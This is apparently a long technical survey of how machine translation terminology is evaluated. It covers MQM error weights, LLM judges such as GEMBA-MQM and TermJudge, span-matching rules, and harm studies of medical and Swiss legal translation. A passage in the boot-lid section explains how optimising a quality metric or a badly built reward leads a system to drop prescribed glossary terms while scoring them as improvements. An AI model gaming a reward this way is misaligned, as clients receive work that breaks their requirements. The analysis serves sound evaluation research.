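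Human annotators see more context than the metrics do. Under the bio-MQM guidelines, annotators judge each segment as part of its document and mark inconsistent terminology as an error, so a translation that would be acceptable elsewhere counts as wrong if it doesn't fit the document. Zouhar and colleagues ran every metric on isolated sentences because some had no version for documents. Some of the disagreement between the metrics and the annotators may therefore come from context that the metrics never received. *Omnilingual MT* also compared metrics with human judgements and found that the metrics missed problems apparent only at paragraph level.

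Extending a metric to longer texts doesn't necessarily help it catch inconsistent terminology. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) introduces SEGALE, which matches the sentences of a long translation with those of the source and runs an existing metric on each pair. It also detects sentences that the translation system omitted or invented, which an older matching tool tended to merge with their neighbours. Its scores correlate with human judgements about as well as they would with perfectly matched sentences. But the version entered at WMT25 averages sentence scores to get the document's score, so the manual with two names for the camshaft would still score well.

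This premise is becoming less true of new metrics. WMT's 2026 evaluation task focused mainly on quality in context and used segments several sentences long. A metric that processes a whole passage could detect that a term has changed. But longer segments make each term a smaller part of the score, as in the 100-word paragraph with the wrong insulin. A single score for a long passage can't show whether the metric missed the inconsistency or detected it and gave it little weight.

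### The boot lid and the trunk lid

These weaknesses matter more when a system uses a quality score to choose or rewrite its translations. Liao and Melero saw this with the Polish sentence about the boot lid and the trunk lid. The version that follows the glossary repeats the prescribed term (*zarówno klapa bagażnika, jak i klapa bagażnika*). CometKiwi scored a smoother version 0.13 higher, even though it replaces the second use of the term with *pokrywa bagażnika*, a near-synonym that the glossary doesn't allow.

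This gap is more than six times the 0.02 that Hämmerl and colleagues treat as meaningful for metrics of this kind. Liao and Melero also found that, throughout their post-editing stage, CometKiwi consistently gave higher scores to the edits that removed prescribed terms.

CometKiwi isn't obviously wrong here, since a human editor would also remove the repetition. Liao and Melero leave open what the ideal translation would be and how the terminology task should score it. But a client who requires *klapa bagażnika* has already decided which term to use, and the metric has no access to that requirement.

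A system that keeps whichever version CometKiwi scores higher will therefore remove prescribed terms and record each removal as an improvement. Liao and Melero suspect that any system optimising a quality metric in a terminology task has this problem and needs a separate check that it follows the glossary. Optimisation can also make the metric less informative. Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis on a selection of systems to examine the effect of tuning systems to raise metric scores. On that selection, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's stayed at about 0.79.

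The glossary check also has to count every required occurrence of a term. Suppose a reward gives equal weight to the CometKiwi score and to the share of prescribed terms in the output. The smoother Polish version gains ½ × 0.13 = 0.065 for quality. If the program requires *klapa bagażnika* twice, that version loses ½ × ½ = 0.25 for the missing occurrence, and the version that follows the glossary scores higher. But if the program only checks whether each entry's target appears somewhere in the sentence, a single *klapa bagażnika* satisfies both entries. The smoother version then loses nothing for terminology and scores higher, so training would teach the model to break the glossary.

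## Judging errors by type and severity

MQM annotators record the type and severity of each error, and a formula then turns these marks into a score. The marks show whether a translation lost points for a clumsy phrase or for the wrong kind of insulin, which a general quality score can't do. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), WMT's evaluation task uses expert MQM annotation as the standard for checking other metrics.

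### From marked errors to a score

Consider again the leaflet that tells patients to inject short-acting instead of long-acting insulin. The annotator takes the first three of these steps, and a program takes the fourth:

1. Mark the span, meaning the exact words that are wrong. Here that is *short-acting*.
2. Choose a type. MQM groups types under headings such as accuracy, fluency, style and terminology. This error could go under terminology, or under accuracy as a mistranslation.
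3. Choose a severity. In the definitions that Semenov and colleagues used for WMT25, a minor error doesn't affect comprehension. A major error disrupts the text or distorts its meaning but leaves it understandable, and a critical error makes it incomprehensible or misleading. The wrong insulin is misleading, so it is critical.
4. Add up the weights of all the errors.

With the most common weights for minor and major errors, the sum is

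penalty = minor errors + 5 × major errors + w × critical errors

The weight w varies between studies. Suppose a second translation of the leaflet names the right insulin but has three major errors elsewhere.

| Weights | One critical error | Three major errors | Better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT25 terminology task (w = 10) | 10 | 15 | The one with the wrong insulin |
| Galen study (w = 25) | 25 | 15 | The one with the right insulin |
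| No separate critical level | 5 | 15 | The one with the wrong insulin |

The last row uses a scale that *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes as standard. It counts major errors as 5, minor errors as 1 and punctuation errors as 0.1. The wrong insulin therefore counts as 5, the same as any other major error.

The weight w is the number of major errors that count as much as one critical error, which is two at WMT25 and five in the Galen study. The right value depends on how the translation will be used, so it can't be determined from the texts alone. A company that pays editors to correct every text may care mainly about the number of errors to fix, while a hospital that hands out leaflets unchecked should care far more about critical errors.

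Whatever the weight, enough small errors can also add up to the same penalty as a large one. With w = 25, a long leaflet with 25 trivial errors gets the same penalty as one that names the wrong drug. A rule that fails any translation with a critical error, like the stricter rule in the Galen study, avoids this.

MQM takes a lot of expert time, so Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler method, *error span annotation*. Annotators mark the span and severity of each error, then give an overall score themselves. They don't record error types, so the results can't show how many errors concern terms.

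### How models imitate annotators

Language models can now annotate translation errors. In 2023 Kocmi and Federmann introduced GEMBA-MQM, which gives GPT-4 the source, the translation and three worked examples in a single prompt and asks for a list of errors with types and severities. A program then adds up the error weights, as it would for a human's annotations. In *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), Fernandes and colleagues introduced AutoMQM, which applies the same idea to Google's PaLM models. When they checked its recall, they counted only major errors, since these do the most damage.

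xCOMET, by Guerreiro and colleagues, is a fine-tuned metric instead of a prompted model. It labels each token of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error, and neighbouring tokens with error labels form a span. It predicts severities but not types, so it can't separate a wrong term from a grammatical slip. GemSpanEval, which Google describes in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), also uses a trained model but writes out its list of errors as text.

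GEMBA-MQM lists wrong phrases without their positions, so its output doesn't always show where the errors are. In one English–German test in *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), about 86% of the phrases that Claude Haiku 3.5 listed occurred only once in the translation, so a program could find them. Terms are more likely than other phrases to recur. If a Polish manual has *wałek rozrządu* ("camshaft") ten times and a judge lists it once, the program can't determine which occurrence the judge meant.

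Almaghout and colleagues had four models give the position of each error, but at least 80% of the positions did not match the words the model had quoted. The researchers therefore searched for the quoted words and took the first match. Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) avoid this search in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs* by having OpenAI's o3 put tags around each error in the translation itself, marking its type and severity.

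### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the finance reports

For the finance documents at WMT25, Semenov and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges. Models tend to report too few errors when they judge a long translation all at once, so the judge was given the whole document but marked only three sentences at a time. The prompt also included the glossary entries for those sentences, with the instruction to treat them as "a useful reference, not an absolute rule". A sensible synonym should therefore not be penalized, although the official term accuracy metric counts it as a miss.

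The table shows the average penalty per document, so lower is better.

| System | GPT-4o, no glossary | GPT-4o, proper glossary | GPT-5, no glossary | GPT-5, proper glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlendur | 74.0 | 75.7 | 33.1 | 29.2 |
| CommandA-WMT | 84.8 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 37.7 |
| STITCH | 104.9 | 174.4 | 90.4 | 57.2 |
| MeGuMa | 133.1 | 166.8 | 116.0 | 85.1 |

GPT-4o reported far more errors than GPT-5, which would matter little if both ranked the translations the same way. Their scores put the same two systems on top but showed opposite effects from the glossary. Giving STITCH the proper glossary cut its penalty by more than a third when GPT-5 counted the errors, but raised it by two thirds when GPT-4o did.

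Semenov and colleagues read some of GPT-4o's verdicts and found that it sometimes reported a terminology error where the translation matched the glossary exactly, so they trusted GPT-5 more. STITCH's share of correct terms also rose with the glossary, which fits GPT-5's verdict better. But the researchers did not compare either judge with human annotators, and a judge that reports fewer errors may also miss more.

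The choice of weights matters little here. Based on the published error counts, raising w from 10 to 25 would not change either judge's ranking of the systems with the proper glossary. It would widen the gap between the top two systems in GPT-5's ranking from about 9 points to more than 20, because CommandA-WMT made more critical errors than Erlendur.

The ranking also stayed the same when Semenov and colleagues repeated the evaluation without the glossary in the prompt. But with only four systems, the glossary could have made the judge much better at recognising terms without changing the order.

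### Agreement on which words are wrong

To test a judge, researchers compare its spans with those of human annotators. The result depends on what counts as a match, as Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, show. Suppose a person marks *short-acting* and a model marks *short-acting insulin*:

- If the spans must be identical, the model scores 0.
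- If any overlap is enough, it scores 1.
- With partial credit, precision is the share of the model's 20 characters that the person also marked (12/20 = 0.6), and recall is the share of the person's 12 characters that the model marked (12/12 = 1). The F1 score is 0.75.

A model that marked the whole sentence would still score 1 under the second rule, but about 0.32 with partial credit. Perrella and colleagues artificially lengthened the spans marked by four models and found that the models' scores rose under the any-overlap rule, so that rule is a poor test of error detection.

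They then ranked 13 evaluators on the WMT25 data under each rule. These are some of the positions when they pool the errors from all the texts:

| Evaluator | Identical spans | Any overlap | Partial credit | WMT25's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| One of Yeom and colleagues' entries | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 |

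The tagged output of o3 therefore ranks first or next to last, depending on the rule. Scoring each text separately and averaging the results changes the ranking even more. With this averaging, one evaluator that had ranked last under three of the four rules ranked first under all four. Perrella and colleagues suspect that the averaging favours evaluators that report few errors, since an evaluator that reports none gets full marks on every text without errors.

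WMT25's rule can give too little weight to terminology errors. It counts characters across the whole translation, so a long span affects the score more than a short one. A wrong term is often only a word or two, while an awkward clause can be many times as long, yet the severity of an error in MQM does not depend on its length. Perrella and colleagues recommend giving partial credit for each span separately, which gives the wrong term the same weight as the awkward clause.

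Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on WMT texts from 2023, which three rounds of human annotators had already marked. The table shows F1 scores under the any-overlap rule. From the second row on, the severity or type must also match.

| What must match | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| The words only | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
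| Major severity | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor severity | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Type: mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Type: inappropriate for context | 0.07 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Type: inconsistent use | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The last two types are the terminology errors in these MQM guidelines. Both the models and the human annotators did badly on them. When one annotator marked a term as inappropriate for its context, another seldom marked the same words with the same type. A single annotator's count of terminology errors is therefore unreliable, and a model can't do much better when annotators agree so little.

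In another dataset, about 60% of the translations from English into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The annotators and the models were both instructed to give these translations a score of zero. The annotators did so, but the models gave high scores because the translations were accurate. A judge that ignores language variety in this way would probably also accept a legal term from Germany in a text for South Tyrol.

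These results may understate what current models can do, because Almaghout and colleagues used one prompt and turned reasoning off or down for the three open models. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares four other models with professional annotators on translated test questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2 came closest to the annotators, with an average F1 of 0.55 when overlapping positions counted as a match. The two studies used different texts, so this score doesn't show that GPT-5.2 agrees with people better than people agree with each other. WMT included a subtask for marking error spans in 2025 and 2026.

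### Annotating specialised translations

Most of these tests use general texts. *Testing LLMs’ Capabilities in Annotating Translations Based on an Error Typology* (Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler, 2025) uses specialised ones, English abstracts of language technology papers translated into French. A professional translator marked 399 errors in DeepL's translations of 35 abstracts and 193 in ChatGPT's translations of 25. ChatGPT then annotated the same translations.

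The researchers adapted MQM to specialised texts by dividing terminology errors into ten subtypes. Their prompt defined every error type, and they attached the 50-page manual they had written for human annotators.

On DeepL's translations, ChatGPT found most of the errors and raised fairly few false alarms. It also classified the errors well, but only when the prompt was detailed. The test was lenient, because a single shared character counted as a match and the translator had given each error more than two acceptable labels on average. Only one translator labelled the errors, so the study doesn't measure how far a second expert would have agreed.

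ChatGPT was much worse at judging errors in its own translations than in DeepL's. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of self-assessment, which is plausible, since a model that lacks the knowledge to translate a term correctly will probably miss the mistake afterwards. But part of the drop may be due to ChatGPT's translations having fewer errors, about 26 per thousand words compared with 38 in DeepL's. If ChatGPT raised the same number of false alarms in both sets, they would make up a larger share of the errors it reported in its own translations, lowering its precision.

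### How TermJudge works

GPT-4o's mistake on the finance reports is easy to prevent, because a program can check for exact matches before it consults a model. The metric in *TermJudge* does this and asks a model, GPT-4.1-mini, only about the remaining translations. It needs a glossary but no reference translation. Software first finds every occurrence of a glossary concept in the source, including variants such as acronyms and shortened forms, and the words that translate it. The metric then works in five steps:

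1. Reference selection. If the glossary translates the exact form in the source, that translation is the reference. Otherwise the metric takes the system's own most frequent translation and has the model check it. If the model rejects it, the model writes a new one without seeing any system's output.
2. Comparison. A program reduces both versions to their dictionary forms. If they match, the occurrence counts as *conforming*.
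3. The error question. If they differ, the model decides whether the translation is wrong in itself, and if so chooses one of 13 labels.
4. The consistency question. If the translation is not wrong, the model decides whether it fits the way the document translates the concept elsewhere. The variation is then either *justified* or *unjustified*.
5. Scoring. Each verdict has a penalty, and the document's score is the average over all occurrences. Conforming and justified translations cost nothing.

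For all terms that occur only once, the metric skips the consistency question and goes straight to the error question, because such a term will always match itself if the reference is the system's own translation.

One research paper in the tests uses *similarity* 14 times. The glossary has *semantic similarity* but not the short form, so the system's usual translation, *similarité*, became the reference after the model approved it. Twelve occurrences matched it, and the other two were translated as *similitudes*. The model accepted *similitudes* as correct French but classified both changes as unjustified.

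The consistency question has seven labels for good reasons to vary a term, such as a first mention, avoiding repetition within a sentence, or emphasising one aspect of a concept. These labels would cover the French translations of *reported speech* and *pitch* that a plain consistency score penalises. Three more labels cover bad variation. One of them, *neutralisation*, applies when the translation uses one form where the author used two, for example *néphrolithotomie percutanée* for both "percutaneous nephrolithotomy" and its acronym, PNL.

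The model rarely used the finer labels. On a set of research papers, it chose avoiding repetition or emphasis as the reason in fewer than 1 in 200 cases. In about 4 in 5 cases, it chose the label for a translation already established in the document.

### Types of terminology error

The 13 error labels condense a list of 23 that Cornejo Cárcamo and colleagues developed for human annotators. Seven of them describe ways of choosing the wrong equivalent. The examples come from geoscience.

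| Error | English | Wrong French | Expected French | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term for a related concept | *tremor* | *tremblement de terre* (earthquake) | *trémor* | 1 |
| Paraphrase | *lithospheric mantle* | *couche profonde sous la croûte terrestre* | *manteau lithosphérique* | 1 |
| Invented literal translation (calque) | *earthquake swarm* | *sillage sismique* | *essaim sismique* | 3 |
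| General word | *repeaters* | *répétiteurs* | *séismes répétitifs* | 3 |
| Left in English | *megathrusts* | *megathrusts* | *mégachevauchements* | 4 |
| Fixed name or acronym translated | *MORB* | *BDRM* | *MORB* | 4 |
| One part wrong | *fault patches* | *taches de faille* | *zones de faille* | 4 |

The other six labels cover problems such as misread phrase structure (4), faulty grammar around the term (1) and altered content (1), which includes terms the system omitted or invented.

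These penalties also reflect a value judgement, but a different one from MQM's. They measure how far a translation departs from good terminology, not what might happen to a reader who trusts it. Writing *short-acting insulin* for *long-acting insulin* falls into the first row, with a penalty of 1, because *short-acting insulin* is an established term for a related concept. Leaving *megathrusts* in English gets a penalty of 4, although a geologist would understand it immediately.

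More labels don't necessarily help a model judge errors more precisely. With all 23 labels in the prompt instead of 13, the model was worse even at telling errors from correct terms. Its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.7%, and its false alarms rose from 362 to 440. Minder and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because a fuller explanation of the labels helped ChatGPT, not a longer list.

### TermJudge against human annotators

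The first test checks verdicts on individual terms. Two annotators, working together, labeled 3,373 terms in ten geoscience articles that a single system had translated from English into French, and found errors in 1,019. TermJudge's model caught 61% of those errors, and 63% of the errors it reported were real. Its overall accuracy was 77.5%, only 7.7 points above the 69.8% it would have scored by answering "no error" every time.

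Its choice of labels was much less reliable. Across 15 classes (the 13 errors, unjustified variation and no error), the average F1 score was only 0.196. This average counts rare classes as much as common ones, which lowers it, but some individual results are also poor:

- Invented calques are the clearest weakness. The model accepted 40 of 65 as correct. In one case it stated that *friction à taux et état* was an established French term, although the annotators had marked it as an invention.
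- The model detected 215 of the 227 terms with altered content but gave most of them the wrong label.
- Of 101 terms whose only fault was inconsistency, it flagged 4 as unjustified. The annotators' guidelines record variation without deciding whether it has a good reason, so the two were partly answering different questions.

The second test uses whole systems. *TermJudge* adds terms to the English–French part of Zouhar and colleagues' biomedical annotations to create BioMQM-Terms. This dataset has 50 documents, 729 concepts and 13,200 pairs of a term and its translation, from eight translation systems and two human translations.

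An MQM error overlaps 21.7% of those pairs, but only a fifth of these are labelled "terminology", and the rest are labelled accuracy, grammar or style. Counting only the errors labelled "terminology" would miss most of the problems that involve terms. However, a fifth is probably too low an estimate of true terminology errors, because an error can overlap a term without concerning it. For example, an annotator who marks a whole clause as awkward also marks every term in it.

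To score terminology by human judgement, *TermJudge* therefore counts every error that overlaps a term, whatever its label, with the weights 25, 5 and 1. It then compares systems by *soft pairwise accuracy*. For each pair of systems, one significance test on the human scores and another on the metric's scores give the p-values p₁ and p₂, and

agreement = 1 − |p₁ − p₂|

The final figure is the average over all pairs. For example, if the human scores give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.20, the agreement is 0.82. A random metric would average about 0.59 on this data.

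| Method | Agreement on systems | Agreement on segments |
|---|---|---|
| TermJudge | 0.844 | 0.606 |
| GEMBA-MQM, only on terms that differ from the reference | 0.803 | 0.597 |
| CometKiwi, only on terms that differ from the reference | 0.786 | 0.599 |
| GEMBA-MQM, any error that mentions terminology | 0.775 | 0.586 |
| GEMBA-MQM, whole text | 0.736 | 0.583 |
| MetricX-24, whole text | 0.736 | 0.586 |
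| Glossary matching | 0.730 | 0.595 |
| CometKiwi, whole text | 0.729 | 0.591 |
| GEMBA-MQM, only errors of type "terminology" | 0.689 | 0.583 |

TermJudge agrees with the experts better than general quality estimation does, at 0.844 against about 0.73. The last row again shows how little the terminology label captures, since GEMBA-MQM did worse with its errors filtered by that label than with all of them.

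Much of TermJudge's advantage comes from focusing on the terms that differ from the reference. CometKiwi improved from 0.729 to 0.786 when it scored only those terms, without any questions about error types or consistency. TermJudge's remaining lead over that version, and over a similarly restricted version of GEMBA-MQM, is not statistically significant at system level. At segment level, the lead is significant but very small.

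The penalties may also have helped TermJudge's system-level agreement. *TermJudge* states that each broad label gets the penalty of its mildest subtype, but in the full list the broad label for altered content has a penalty of 1, while all three of its subtypes have a penalty of 4. In tests with other weights, raising the broad label's penalty lowered system-level agreement by about three and a half points on average. TermJudge would probably still come first, though by a smaller margin, since it leads its closest rival by 5.6 points in the same analysis.

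When *TermJudge* leaves out terms that occur only once in a document, it loses its lead. Agreement falls to 0.750, while simple glossary matching reaches 0.778, and none of the system-level differences involving TermJudge is significant. The metric's main new idea is to judge a term in light of its other translations, which is impossible for terms that occur once. The biomedical documents are also very short, averaging about 150 words. They provide good evidence that the metric can judge isolated terms, but almost none that it can judge consistency over a long text.

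All of this evidence comes from English-to-French translation. The prompts contain French examples and rules, so another target language would need new ones. Nobody has measured how much the verdicts change with a different model or prompt wording.

### Judging when the glossary is binding

*TermJudge* also applies the metric to the four models that Dahan and colleagues tested with and without a glossary. The glossary improved every model's score. The share of terms with a wrong equivalent fell from 11.7% to 8.4% on the research papers and from 18.6% to 9.3% on the talks.

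*TermJudge* concludes that glossaries remove errors, not valid variation, which is fair for the talks but too strong for the papers. There, justified variation fell by 2.4 points, from 11.6% to 9.2% of terms, while wrong equivalents fell by 3.3 points. Some of the drop in justified variation may be harmless, because much of what the metric counts as justified is a consistent preference for a word other than the glossary's.

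That kind of preference is a problem if the glossary is binding. In one case, the glossary gave *thérapeutique* for *treatment*, but the system wrote *traitement* throughout. Because the model flagged no error and the document was consistent, every occurrence was counted as justified and drew no penalty. A repair manual that always used *wałek rozrządu* where the client required *wał rozrządu* could get a perfect score in the same way, even though its term accuracy for that entry would be zero.

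A client with binding terms therefore still needs a strict count for those entries. Sending only the other entries to the model would also save money. Judging the biomedical dataset took about 12,000 calls to GPT-4.1-mini and cost about $6, while matching terms against a glossary needs no calls.

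## Errors that matter in medicine and law

A *consequential error* is one that would change what a reader does or what a text legally requires. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an emergency department. A doctor wrote that a patient should "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. To *hold* a medicine means to stop taking it for now, but Google Translate translated this into Chinese as an instruction to keep taking it, an error that clinicians rated life-threatening.

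Another sentence in the study began "You were seen in the ED today", with ED meaning emergency department. The Chinese version translated ED as "education department room". The sentence is clumsy and uses the wrong term, but the patient already knows where the visit took place. The clinicians rated the error clinically insignificant.

MQM severity levels don't separate these cases well, because they describe damage to the text. Both translations distort the original, so an annotator could reasonably mark both errors as major or critical. A count of correct terms ranks the two translations in the wrong order, because *kidney medicine* is a correct term and *education department* isn't.

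In legal translation, an error as small as a wrong preposition can matter. Suppose a statute lets people appeal within 30 days, and a translation lets them appeal after 30 days. Every legal term may be correct, but a reader who relies on the translation will miss the deadline.

### Google Translate in the emergency department

Khoong and colleagues ran 100 sets of doctors' typed discharge instructions, 647 sentences in all, through Google Translate into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators then translated the output back into English. Two clinicians judged whether each sentence was accurate and how much harm each error could do, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones accurate, and found potentially harmful errors in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese.

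Each patient receives a whole set of instructions, so the risk per patient is higher than these per-sentence rates. The Chinese translations of the 100 sets contained 50 harmful sentences. If those sentences were spread randomly across the sets, about 40 of the 100 patients would have received at least one, compared with about 14 for Spanish.

Medical terminology made harmful errors more likely in the Chinese translations, where they occurred in 12% of the sentences with medical terms and about 5% of the others. In Spanish there was little difference. Typing mistakes in the English also raised the risk. One doctor wrote "low back stain" instead of "strain", and Google Translate's literal translation described the patient as having a spot on the back.

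*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 common phrases in seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers from outside health care explained in English what each translation meant. Their answers kept the original meaning 94% of the time for Spanish but only 55% for Armenian, although just two volunteers spoke Armenian.

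Two of the worst errors involved drug names. In Armenian, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became one to take an "anti-tank missile." In Chinese, an instruction to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, became one to stop taking soybean. The Chinese error is more dangerous because nobody would believe the Armenian one, whereas a patient could avoid soybeans and keep taking Coumadin. A glossary of drug names would guard against both errors.

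### Harm ratings for newer systems

Language models have done well in Spanish. *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with professional translators on 20 sets of instructions for children's care. Three other professionals marked the errors. The average MQM scores differed by 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, within the 5-point margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence.

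An MQM score doesn't measure harm directly, but *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) included ratings of the risk of harm. Two physicians and two medical interpreters rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Spanish translations of 100 sets of discharge instructions from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or below meant that a translation was not good enough for clinical use. The average rating for risk of harm was 5.0, the best possible.

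Only one translation received a 3, and no other problem was serious enough to need a review. A single reviewer gave that score for translating *concussion* as *conmoción cerebral*, which the team then accepted as one of several valid Spanish names for a concussion, along with *concusión*. The study had no professional translations for comparison, and the researchers had refined their prompt on other instructions from the same hospital.

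Translation accuracy varies by language. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the review *Beyond translation* reports accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instruction sets.

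In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 20 short texts in six languages. The 42 raters were linguists, clinicians and family caregivers. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's Armenian translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations. Its Somali translations were also weak, and its Chinese and Arabic ones were generally somewhat below the professional level. Its Spanish and Bengali translations were about as good as the professional versions.

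The Bengali result is surprising because researchers usually count Bengali among the languages with little digital text. A hospital therefore can't safely predict translation quality from the amount of text available in a language, and has to test each language it uses. The ratings are also rough, since the raters agreed only moderately in every language except Armenian.

Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, used ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators found no potentially harmful errors from ChatGPT-4 and five from Copilot and Google Translate, several of them involving abbreviations. But each tool produced only 12 translations. A tool that made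 a harmful error in one translation in five would still have about a 7% chance of making none in 12.

None of these results shows how often professional translators make harmful errors. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, measured that too. They divided 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Translators who didn't know which version came from a machine rated the errors in each section:

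- **Harms the patient.** One translation told parents to check the position of the "test tube" before each feeding, where the English had *nasogastric tube*, a feeding tube that runs through the nose.
- **Impairs care.** A warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".
- **Delays care.** Part of a list of reasons to call the cardiologist was unintelligible.
- **Unclear effect.** *Lethargy* became "excessive sleeping".
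- **No effect.** The translation left out "on-call" but kept the doctor's role and telephone number.

Martos and colleagues counted errors at the first three levels as clinically impactful. The table shows how many sections and how many complete sets of instructions contained such an error.

| Language | Machine, sections | Professional, sections | Machine, complete sets | Professional, complete sets |
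|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Professional translators also made errors that could affect care, including in more than half of the Chinese sets of instructions. The machine was far worse than the professionals in three languages but matched them in Spanish, where each had ten sections with such errors. The machine's ten sections were spread over eight sets of instructions and the professionals' over four. That difference is not statistically significant, but it shows why equal error rates may not mean equal numbers of patients at risk.

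This study used Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system. The hospital chose it over a language model because its language staff preferred it in a small trial and its technical managers worried that a language model might invent content. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a language model would translate into Somali. The hospital also trained the system on its own translated leaflets in three of the languages, but its staff judged that this helped only in Vietnamese.

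The rates from different studies aren't directly comparable because Khoong and colleagues counted sentences, Martos and colleagues counted longer sections, and their scales of harm differ. All the harm ratings are predictions, since none of the researchers checked what patients did at home. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2023 and 2024, so the poor results in Armenian may no longer hold for current models.

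### Swiss laws and court rulings

Swiss federal laws have German, French and Italian versions, and all three are binding. Some laws also have Romansh and English versions. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 180,000 translation pairs built from official texts. It covers laws, Supreme Court press releases, and *headnotes*, which are official summaries of the court's landmark rulings.

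Lawyers scored four systems' translations from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, using the official translation as a reference. They had agreed in advance how many points to deduct for different errors.

| System | Laws | Headnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| o1 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, fine-tuned on Swiss legal texts | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400 7B, a dedicated translation model | 83.8 | 71.8 |

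The lawyers co-wrote the paper, but they showed no sign of favouring their team's fine-tuned Qwen model, which they ranked well below Claude. They did so even though, across the full test set, the Qwen model's translations were closer to the official wording, with higher chrF scores than Claude's on both laws and headnotes.

Two lawyers scored each translation. They gave identical scores almost half the time and differed by less than 30 points in 92% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for headnotes. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that lawyers may miss different details in headnotes, or disagree about which ones matter, because headnotes are longer and leave more room for interpretation.

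The researchers also built an LLM judge, SwiLTra-Judge, which averages scores from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its prompt contains deduction rules like the lawyers' own. Judges with these rules had an average correlation of 0.42 with the lawyers' scores, compared with about 0.33 for judges that simply gave a score. The final version reached 0.53, compared with 0.48 for xCOMET and less than 0.2 for BERTScore.

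Niklaus and colleagues report that their judge is significantly better than xCOMET, but the evidence is weak. They tested significance as if each correlation were the average of 368 separate measurements, when it is a single figure calculated from 368 translations, so the results look much more certain than they are. They had also removed the 8% of translations on which the lawyers disagreed most, which probably raised the correlations of all the metrics.

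A correlation of 0.53 also allows serious disagreement about which systems are best. When the judge scored the whole benchmark, MADLAD-400 came first on laws, although the lawyers had ranked it last of the four systems. The judge's scores for the top systems were close, and it scored many more texts than the lawyers did, but a law firm that relied on it could still have chosen the system its own lawyers liked least.

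The scores also do not show how many errors would change someone's rights or duties because, as with MQM penalties, several harmless slips can count as much as one wrong deadline. The later tests from South Tyrol measure whether a system chooses the right local legal term, not the legal effect of a mistake.

### Asking questions about a translation

Rating harm takes people who know both languages and the field. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, developed a method for someone who knows only the source language, such as a doctor who has to decide whether to hand out a French leaflet. It asks the same questions of the source and of the translation, and compares the answers:

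1. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in an English sentence. A second model discards any that the sentence contradicts.
2. Llama 3, an open language model, uses the sentence and the facts to write about three questions.
3. Llama answers the questions from the English sentence.
4. Google Translate puts the translation back into English, and Llama answers the same questions from that version.
5. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is.

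If aᵢ is the answer to question i from the source, bᵢ the answer from the back-translation, and N the number of questions, then

AskQE = [ similarity(a₁, b₁) + … + similarity(a_N, b_N) ] / N

Suppose the English is "Hold the kidney medicine until you speak with your kidney doctor", and the translation comes back as "Keep taking kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor". The questions and answers below are invented, and similarity is the F1 score for shared words.

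| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the translation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should you do with the kidney medicine? | hold it | keep taking it | 0.40 |
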